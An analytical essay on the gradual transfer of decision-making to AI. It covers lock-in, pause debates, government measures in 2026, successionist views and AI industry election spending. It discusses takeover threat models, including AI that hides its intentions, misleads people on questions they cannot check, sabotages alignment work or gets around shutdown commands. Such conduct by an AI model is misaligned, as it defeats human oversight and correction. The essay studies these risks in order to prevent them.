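
White-collar employment gives a rough idea of the delay. It peaked by April 2023, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs came out about three and a half years later, in November 2026, even though governments count employment every month. People still disagree about the cause.

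Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast control passes to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes 1% of a society's important decisions today and that the point of no return comes at 50%. The table shows how much time would be left if people first noticed the change at 16%, or at 4% with better measurement.

| AI's share doubles every | Time left from 16% | Time left from 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
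| 5 years | 8.2 years | 18.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 6 months | 10 months | 22 months |

If people then needed three and a half years to agree on what they were seeing, a doubling time of five years would leave them time to act. With a doubling time of two years, they would be slightly too late if they started at 16% but would have almost four years left if they started at 4%. With a doubling time of six months, they would be too late in both cases. Early measurement is most valuable for a takeover that lasts one or two decades, because a slower one gives people time anyway and a much faster one would leave too little time even if they measured early.

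The example assumes that influence over decisions is what counts. If Kokotajlo is right that AI could neutralise its opponents before it changes the economy, the point of no return might come while the share was still tiny.

### Measuring human influence

Some useful measures would be fairly easy to start. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors check chatbots' answers, because a chatbot can persuade people only through what it says. An auditor could ask every major chatbot the same thousand questions each month and would notice a sudden change in the answers about taxes or AI regulation, but not a slant that had been there from the beginning. Velez and colleagues also want researchers to record how often persuasive material reaches people in ordinary use, since laboratory studies measure only its effect on people who see it.

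Li and colleagues recommend following the same people and institutions over time. To detect harm, a study would have to define it in advance and then compare people who use AI in different ways. For example, it could test every two years whether planning officials who rely on AI can still judge an application without it.

Neither proposal directly measures who is in control. The rate at which people overrule AI can mislead, because good and bad supervision can produce the same rate. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong, and staff overturn 150 of its decisions, or 1.5%. If 140 of those were mistakes, the staff caught 70% of the errors. If they had picked the 150 at random, only about three would have been mistakes, and the supervision would be worthless. A useful record would therefore have to include how many of the AI's errors people catch, which an agency could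 test by inserting deliberate mistakes.

The measure would also have to record whether people can act on a disagreement. A city could note how long it takes to replace its AI supplier, whether it has reversed a decision in the past year, and how well its offices cope during a week without AI. Somebody other than the supplier should collect the figures, and people should check at least a sample of them by hand. Otherwise the measure would depend on the systems it is meant to measure. Officials who wanted a good score could still cheat, for instance by having a person sign every decision without reading it.

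Such records would be most useful if they began early. Researchers could estimate that 1.5 million office jobs were missing because the United States had been counting those jobs long before AI could do any of them. If nobody records who makes the decisions until AI makes most of them, researchers will have no earlier figure for comparison.

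## Whether the drift could be reversed

People can know about a harm for decades without managing to end it. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and doctors were warning about it by 1925, but Algeria, the last country to allow it in cars, didn't stop until 2021. Measuring a drift toward machine control well would also not be enough to reverse it. People would have to agree on what to undo, cope without the AI they withdrew, and keep others from carrying on.

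### Dependence and lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which an earlier choice can't be undone, either because reversing it would cause too much disruption or because it is too well defended. It can happen even if the AI has a working off switch. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule its staff, order its drugs and decide which patients doctors see first. In the first year, it could go back to its old methods over a weekend. Ten years later, the hospital has got rid of the old software and most of the clerks, and it treats twice as many patients because the AI can handle them. The switch still works, but anyone who used it would have to turn half the patients away.

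Human skills also disappear, and they take longer to replace than software. Imagine a tax authority with 10,000 inspectors that stops recruiting because AI checks the returns. If 4% of the inspectors leave each year, about 6,600 remain after ten years and 4,400 after twenty, and those who remain are out of practice. If the authority starts recruiting again after twenty years and each remaining inspector spends five years training one newcomer, it would have about 8,000 inspectors when the training ends, allowing for further departures.

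Competition puts anyone who turns back alone at a disadvantage. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* compares an AI slowdown to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each does better by breaking the agreement. A company that stops while its rival continues falls behind, and one that continues while its rival stops can take the lead. So each company continues, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Governments that fear each other's armies face the same problem.

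Some of this dependence is avoidable. The hospital could keep its old procedures and practise them for a week each year, as pilots practise flying by hand. But it would be paying for staff and training it hardly ever needed, and a rival that didn't do this would be cheaper. Such practice will probably last only where a regulator requires everyone to do it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive.

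The early internet is an example. In 1990 a handful of engineers could have built proof of identity into it, but few people foresaw online fraud on today's scale. The fraud is now well known, but the design is hard to change because billions of devices rely on it.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He instead advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, and not to rely on any technology so heavily that they couldn't give it up. The hospital's yearly week without AI would follow this advice. Better measurement would also help, by revealing the harm while change was still easy.

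Whether people could reverse the drift depends partly on how fast AI progresses. In a slow takeoff, they might have twenty years in which they understood the effects fairly well and could still act. A fast takeoff could shrink this period to a few months. In a sudden takeover by an AI that had hidden its intentions, there might be no such period.

### Fixing problems as they appear

Davidson is more hopeful about slow problems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may recognise an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup too late, and that whoever is seizing power will fight back. But he argues that people would have years to watch gradual disempowerment happen. They would understand it far better by then than they do now, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. He concludes that most of the work on it can wait. He adds that if everyone were about to lose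 everything, they would all have an extremely strong reason to prevent it.

But that reason would be strongest at the end, when people had the least power left. Earlier, they might be growing richer while their share of decisions shrank, and would have little reason to give up the benefits.

Davidson's argument works best for problems that come in small, separate pieces. If a city finds that its AI wrongly rejects benefit claims, it can pay the claimants and change supplier. The argument works less well when dependence itself is the problem, because the cost of undoing it keeps rising. Suppose undoing it would cost 1% of annual national income today, this cost grows by 30% a year, and voters would accept up to 10%. They would have a little under nine years to act. If AI halved the cost once, they would gain only about two and a half years. If AI instead took 20% off the cost every year, the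 net growth would be just 4% a year and they would have almost sixty years.

To help reverse the drift, AI would have to keep getting better at that task about as fast as people's dependence on it deepened. That might happen, but an AI that gets better at solving this problem probably gets better at other things too, which gives people more reasons to depend on it.

The AI would also have to help honestly, and Davidson limits his argument to AI that isn't misaligned enough to sabotage the work. Developers can't yet be sure of meeting that condition. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*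 (2026).

Davidson describes another way his plan could fail. Even if rigorous studies showed in time, as he expects, that people's AI was misleading them about the future, people might ignore the studies. The AI would be accurate wherever they could check it, so they would see no reason to doubt it on the questions they couldn't check.

### Three technologies that people tried to stop

Judging by past attempts, stopping or limiting a technology seems to be easier when it has few producers, substitutes exist, outsiders can verify who is complying, and people agree about the harm.

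| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Recombinant DNA | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Few producers** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for the most capable models, no for their use |
| **Substitutes** | Good ones within a few years | Other experiments | Expensive until recently | Weaker AI and human workers |
| **Verification** | Good | Weak | Good | Possible for large data centres, poor for algorithms |
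| **Agreed harm** | Mostly | Agreement that harm was possible | Yes among scientists, but governments dispute who should pay | No |
| **Result** | Production almost ended | A pause of about seven months, then safety rules | Emissions still rose | – |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments tightened the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved, much as Collingridge had recommended. The world has since phased out about 99% of the chemicals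 the treaty covers.

The treaty had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could sell the replacements. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were no longer falling as expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. The emissions then dropped again.

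Production of the most advanced AI looks somewhat similar to production of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, because few companies can afford the enormous number of chips it takes. But scientists on another continent could detect secret refrigerant production by measuring the atmosphere, and they couldn't detect a secret training run that way. The substitutes are also worse, since new refrigerants did the same job as the old ones, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power won't be satisfied with weaker AI.

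Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with it, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

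The biologists acted before anybody had been hurt, and so avoided the late half of Collingridge's dilemma. AI is similar in that its worst dangers are still hypothetical and some of the loudest warnings come from its own researchers. However, the biologists worked mainly in universities, and most depended on public money. Genentech, the first company to make a big business of the technique, was founded only in 1976. AI companies already have investors and rivals to consider. The moratorium also had an achievable goal, agreement on how to contain the experiments, so it is a good precedent for a short pause but not for a permanent ban.

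Efforts to cut fossil fuel use have had verification but almost none of the other conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Coal, oil and gas still provide about four fifths of the world's energy. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels have risen by more than half since then. Each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns and suffers only part of the damage. Cheap solar panels have improved the outlook, but they arrived after the world had been building its economies around fossil fuels for a century.

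AI could resemble all three cases at different stages. So far, only a few companies build the most advanced systems, just as only a few made CFCs. But everyday use of AI is spreading through offices, hospitals and homes, and each year it looks more like the use of oil. Stopping companies from building more powerful AI should therefore be much easier than taking existing AI away from people who rely on it. The history gives some support to acting early, but there are only three cases, and the one lasting success involved a product that most people hardly noticed losing.

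### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne identify four main ways humanity could survive AI in the long run. In "technical plateau", AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. In "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", powerful AI arrives but has no goal that leads it to destroy people. In "oversight", powerful AI may be hostile, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

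These are like four layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6% (0.5⁴). If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe someone who puts most hope in a ban and gives the four layers, in order, chances of 5%, 30% (the ban), 20% and 10%. The chance of destruction is then 48%, and it would fall to 27% if the chance of a ban doubled to 60%.

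They consider a span of thousands of years, and they count it as survival if AI rules politically but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Many gentle versions of a gradual takeover would therefore count as survival under their definition, so their figures don't measure the chance that people stay in charge.

A ban would have to last, and Cappelen and colleagues consider several kinds. Governments could allow today's AI but forbid anything more powerful, though that line would be hard to define. They could forbid machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. They could monitor the special chips that large models need, or stop companies from making them. A strong taboo might also develop, like the one against cloning humans.

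Such a ban faces several obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Companies and governments find powerful AI very tempting, and the temptation grows as AI becomes part of daily life. Even people who agreed on the danger might keep racing, because the winner would get the rewards while everyone shared the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues see three ways this could change. The first is reflection and public debate, with the abolition of slavery as a precedent. This can be slow. In Britain, 46 years passed between the first national campaign against the slave trade, in 1787, and the act that ended slavery in most of the empire. A self-interested version might be quicker, with leaders banning more powerful AI because it threatens their own positions. The second way is for AI to persuade people to stop, perhaps to avoid being replaced by a more advanced system.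 But if AI could do that, people might already have lost much of their control.

The third way is through accidents. To produce a ban, an accident would have to be big enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of AI, and hard to prevent with a small change to the system. The incidents of 2026 failed at least the first and last tests, because they did little harm and companies could respond with better monitoring. A slow loss of influence may never produce such an accident, because it has no obvious cause and doesn't happen at a particular moment. This route is therefore more promising against AI that attacks too early than against a gradual takeover.

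The precedents are also mixed. The *Hindenburg* fire in 1937 helped end passenger airships, but aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured nobody, American companies almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors. But two new reactors started up at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, so even this effect faded. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills millions, and neither has led to a ban.

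Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing a small AI disaster could allow a larger one later. For example, a safety system might stop an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody is alarmed and research continues. A few years later, a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Preventing the first disaster would have removed the best chance of a ban. They still favour preventing accidents, since this usually does more good than harm, but they suggest that campaigners prepare to use any accident or near miss to build support for a ban. They also see a reason to favour laws that punish companies after an accident over licences that try to prevent it. Relying on punishment seems risky if the first serious accident could destroy humanity.

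They are pessimistic about oversight too, partly because of what they call "equilibrium fluctuation". Even if AI improves safety methods over time, new dangers will sometimes appear before the methods catch up, and one such period could be enough. The same objection applies to Davidson's plan, because AI's help may keep up with the danger on average and still arrive too late once.

### The dispute over a pause

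A pause is a less ambitious way to stop, and some in the industry support it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in AI ability. Axios reports that both companies said they had halted some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. In September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentioned calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI.

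Supporters of a pause argue that safety research and law-making take time, while AI companies keep moving. Some add that AI will at some point become so dangerous that continuing to develop it would kill everyone within months. If so, people have to pause before that point, and waiting until the last moment would be reckless because nobody knows exactly when that point will come.

Opponents reply that researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so dangerous AI would need fewer chips over time. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut the number by two thirds each year. It would take about 33,000 chips after one year, 3,700 after three, 400 after five and two after ten. To enforce the pause, governments would at first have to watch only giant data centres, but eventually they would have to control home computers, search encrypted messages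 and inspect one another's secret military sites. Opponents don't believe that governments would do this, however frightened they were. Some opponents would prefer the state to take over the leading companies and continue the work slowly under military security.

The same figures also support a short pause. After a year, the dangerous AI would still need tens of thousands of chips, which would be hard to hide. That number would probably fall more slowly than in the example, because researchers who can't do large training runs can't test which algorithms work at that scale. People who favour a short pause think even one year would noticeably improve humanity's chances. They complain that others use the difficulty of pausing forever as an excuse for not pausing at all.

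*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* raises a different objection. This 2023 post was written to make the best case for OpenAI's strategy at the time, though its writers didn't fully accept that case. During a ban on large training runs, companies would keep buying chips. When the ban ended, they could use all of them at once, and AI might improve suddenly. Suppose that every year companies triple their computing power and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. After a one-year pause, the next training run could be nine times as powerful as the last, and after three years it could be 729 times as powerful.

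In Davidson's 2023 model, a factor of about 10,000 separates AI that can do 20% of jobs from AI that can do all of them. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of nine covers about a quarter of that distance, and a factor of 729 covers nearly three quarters. A long pause could therefore turn a slow takeoff into a fast one, unless governments also limited the supply of chips or made companies scale up their training runs gradually afterwards.

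The post also argues that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems and governments can see what they are regulating. One reader guessed that a six-month pause would mean about three fewer months later on. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both were right, pausing in 2023 would have gained six months and lost the equivalent of thirty. But AI now speeds up AI research substantially, so the more valuable period may already have begun, in which case the same argument could now favor a pause.

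The post's other reason for moving fast, in 2023, was that the leading laboratories were few and all Western, which made an agreement easier. That reason has weakened. Today the usual argument against an American slowdown is that China might not join.

Most of this dispute is about how fast AI improves, but a pause in development wouldn't stop people from handing decisions to the AI they already have. During a one-year pause, the imaginary hospital could still dismiss its clerks, and the tax authority could still stop recruiting. A pause is most useful against a sudden takeover by a future system. It would help against a gradual one only if people used the year to protect their own skills and authority, or if it delayed AI that they would have been much more tempted to rely on.

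### What governments had done by December 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. According to Axios, Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. The order is probably the clearest example of a reversal so far, but it came early. Such an order would be far harder to give if thousands of hospitals had relied on the models for ten years.

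Most of the other measures are voluntary or unfinished.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it could reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed, and it is voluntary | A company might withdraw or change a model after a bad audit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in Congress | The government could halt development, remove dangerous abilities and destroy superintelligent systems |
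| Manchester Compact | Britain hopes for an agreement in 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Before a California court | A judge could stop five companies from developing or releasing new models |

President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House accord at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It set no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have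 minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI can complete would grow tenfold during a year-long audit, so the auditor's report would describe a much weaker generation of AI than the latest one. The audits could still improve verification, which any stronger agreement would need. The accord is only a promise, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

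The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

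Under Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would have unusual powers to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

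The bill's definition of superintelligence could make the ban hard to enforce. It covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and those that could easily be modified to do so. That includes AGI and perhaps some AI that businesses already use. The wider the definition, the more the ban would affect systems people already depend on. A narrower definition would be easier to enforce but would let most of the gradual handover continue.

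Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back Congress in November and say AI needs regulation. But bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

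Any national ban would leave other countries free to continue. Britain wants to address this through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

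The first aim amounts to keeping AI reversible. So far it is only an aim, and the G20 can't force its members to keep their promises. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) points out that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The Montreal Protocol also began with modest promises, but it had binding limits and trade restrictions from the start.

A lawsuit could in theory work faster than any treaty. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argue under California's unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's computer systems, and they warn of a permanent loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that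 the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including letting AI improve itself. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

A win would stop new models from these companies, but people could presumably keep using the old ones, and developers outside the court's reach could continue. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to halt one of the country's biggest industries over harms that mostly lie in the future. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still fairly easy to stop but its harms are hard to prove. The companies' own warnings about the danger, which the complaint quotes, may be the best evidence the nonprofits can offer at this stage.

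## Whether groups that favour AI could overrule those who want to stop it

A law against superintelligence would work only if AI companies obeyed it or a government could make them. Neither is certain, even in a country where most voters want AI development to stop. The minority who own AI companies, build AI or earn a living from it may be able to carry on anyway, because they control the chips and the expertise and can spend heavily on elections. As AI takes over more work, they may also need less cooperation from everyone else.

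Even if a majority wanted to stop AI development, a small group that carried on could decide the outcome for everyone. If twenty companies could each build a dangerous AI, and each had an independent 90% chance of respecting a ban, the chance that all twenty would respect it would be only about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). Researchers have paid little attention to this side of the problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of big technology companies.

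### Builders against opponents

In 2005 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis published *The Artilect War*, which predicts that people will go to war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" want to build them and see this as humanity's highest purpose. "Terrans" want to prevent it, because artilects might exterminate people. De Garis expected the war to come in the second half of this century and to kill billions.

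In de Garis's argument, Terrans believe they would have no chance once artilects exist, so they have to attack before then. Cosmists can foresee this and arm themselves early, which gives the Terrans more reason to attack soon. He assumes that the two sides can't compromise, and that people will choose a side according to their beliefs about humanity's place in the universe.

Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc with a more ordinary motive. Its members are entrepreneurs, employees of AI companies, and workers at the firms that supply and service those companies, all of whom need AI to keep expanding. People who experience AI mainly as lost work or lost freedom might form a resistance movement and see the loyalists as their enemy. Feelings could also decide which side people join. Someone with no financial stake in AI might become a loyalist because they love an AI companion, and someone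 who feels that AI is running their life might rebel against it.

Jedlička considers such a conflict plausible but not inevitable, since governments could share out the gains from AI or protect some jobs. The two sides would also overlap. A nurse might lose half her work to AI while her pension fund owns shares in the company that made it.

People favour AI for different reasons. Successionists accept or even welcome machines replacing humanity. Optimists expect AI to make people's lives better, and others have money at stake. Convincing evidence that AI was about to kill everyone would turn most optimists and investors against it, but it might not change a successionist's mind.

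### People who would accept being replaced

Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that a gradual handover to AI would end in extinction, expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate humanity's replacement. In Critch's account, these people gain power from the replacement for a while, until AI replaces them too. They don't need to conspire or even agree. One person may think of AI as humanity's child and another may think humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and they can work on the same project without discussing it.

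A small group could gain power this way if it let machines run its businesses while other people held back. Suppose 5% of people own 5% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The group would own half the world's wealth in just under thirteen years. But 30% a year is very fast growth, and the other 95% of people could tax the group, refuse to trade with it or copy its methods.

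The estimate of 1% to 10% comes largely from Critch's conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Nobody else can check these conversations, and people sometimes tell a colleague things they would never act on. AI developers are also unlikely to be typical of humanity, but their views matter more than most people's because they could build the AI systems involved. If 5,000 people worked on the most advanced systems, 10% would be 500 people.

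Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) offers similar evidence from an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. A Vox reporter attended the symposium in New York in September 2025, as did staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. A researcher at a major AI company told the reporter that it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

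Vox concludes that this is not a fringe view, but people go to events for many reasons, including curiosity. The organiser, Dan Faggella, seemed to think the view was rare. When a former member of Congress told the audience that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

Torres (2025) claims in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that support for replacing humanity is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that people should engineer their own extinction once the same resources could give artificial creatures better lives.

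Torres makes the group look larger by including people who don't clearly belong in it. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, but he is also one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence. Another is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who signed up to have his brain preserved so that someone could upload it to a computer. Wanting to live longer in another form is little evidence of whether he wants other people replaced. Torres shows that some influential people hold successionist views, but not how many.

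### The optimists' case

Optimists don't want AI to replace anyone, and many think that stopping it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI could prevent half of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about five million more deaths. That is about 0.06% of the world's population, so by a simple count of lives among people alive today, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points.

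Many people who fear AI think a pause would lower the risk far more than that. People who see almost no risk will think a pause would kill millions of patients for nothing. Both groups may want to save as many lives as possible and disagree only about the danger. But the calculation probably overestimates how many deaths a pause would cause, because researchers could keep using existing AI to look for drugs, and clinical trials would take years anyway.

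Economic growth is another reason to continue. If AI added one percentage point to growth every year, incomes after thirty years would be about 35% higher than they would otherwise be. This might mean larger houses and longer holidays in a rich country, and it could mean clean water and a clinic within walking distance in a poor one.

Many optimists also worry about falling behind. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the most powerful AI would belong to a government that American voters can't remove. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. This argument can persuade even people who think AI is dangerous, since they may believe a rival would build it less carefully. But the argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful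 AI will be able to control it.

Optimists and people with money at stake are probably far more numerous and powerful than successionists. They could overrule their opponents with a clear conscience, because they would think the danger exaggerated. The concern about a determined minority therefore doesn't depend on whether Critch's percentages are right.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Financial interests are easier to observe than beliefs. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

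The AI industry is divided over regulation. The largest political network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation under a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. A company with a financial stake in AI therefore doesn't always oppose regulation, although strict rules can also burden its competitors.

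White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives results race by race. The table combines some of them with Stan's.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
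| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, then $612,000 from a group that wants stronger regulation against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The New York primary was by far the most expensive of these contests. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. The industry's opponents of regulation spent $8.1 million on the race, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

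On the day after the election, White counted twelve competitive races with a known winner. The side that AI and cryptocurrency groups supported had lost nine of them. Across the twelve races, these groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending. Cryptocurrency groups spent over $64 million on a single defeat, in Ohio's Senate race, and without it the losing side's total would have been less than $11 million.

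A super PAC can also make itself look successful by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, could claim winners in 86 of its 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public Citizen regards Fairshake as the model for the AI super PACs. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

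It is hard to tell whether the industry's money was useless or was spent in a bad year for the candidates it backed. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres contributed to the Democrats' victories, but voters had many other reasons to change parties. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

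### Whether the money bought policy

The AI industry's main demand was a national framework that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies thought fifty sets of rules would slow them down and help China. Before the campaign, the Senate had removed a provision overriding state laws from a bill, and the election then gave control of Congress to a party that says AI needs regulation. The industry's campaign spending has so far brought it little progress towards this framework.

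Companies that want to keep building AI only have to prevent a new law, which is much easier than passing one. Suppose a bill to stop AI has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with a 50% chance at each stage. It has about a 6% chance of becoming law. If lobbying lowers the chance in committee to 25%, the overall chance falls to about 3%, even if the industry's preferred candidates win no elections.

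Spending can also frighten politicians. A state legislator who sees $8.1 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and there would be no record of that decision. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence came from this kind of fear and that their defeats have weakened it. The same may be true of the AI groups.

### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for slowing AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, so the need to compete, which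 is the main argument against a slowdown, seems to persuade politicians more than voters.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. So in the United States, there doesn't yet seem to be a majority in favour of stopping AI that a minority could overrule. But a large majority wants slower progress, and AI has instead been improving faster than before.

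Polls also don't measure how much people would give up for what they want. Somebody may tell an interviewer that AI is moving too fast, but still use a chatbot and vote based on petrol prices. An investor with $10 billion in AI companies will care about AI policy every day. Small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake, which helps explain why AI companies can be unpopular and still get much of what they want.

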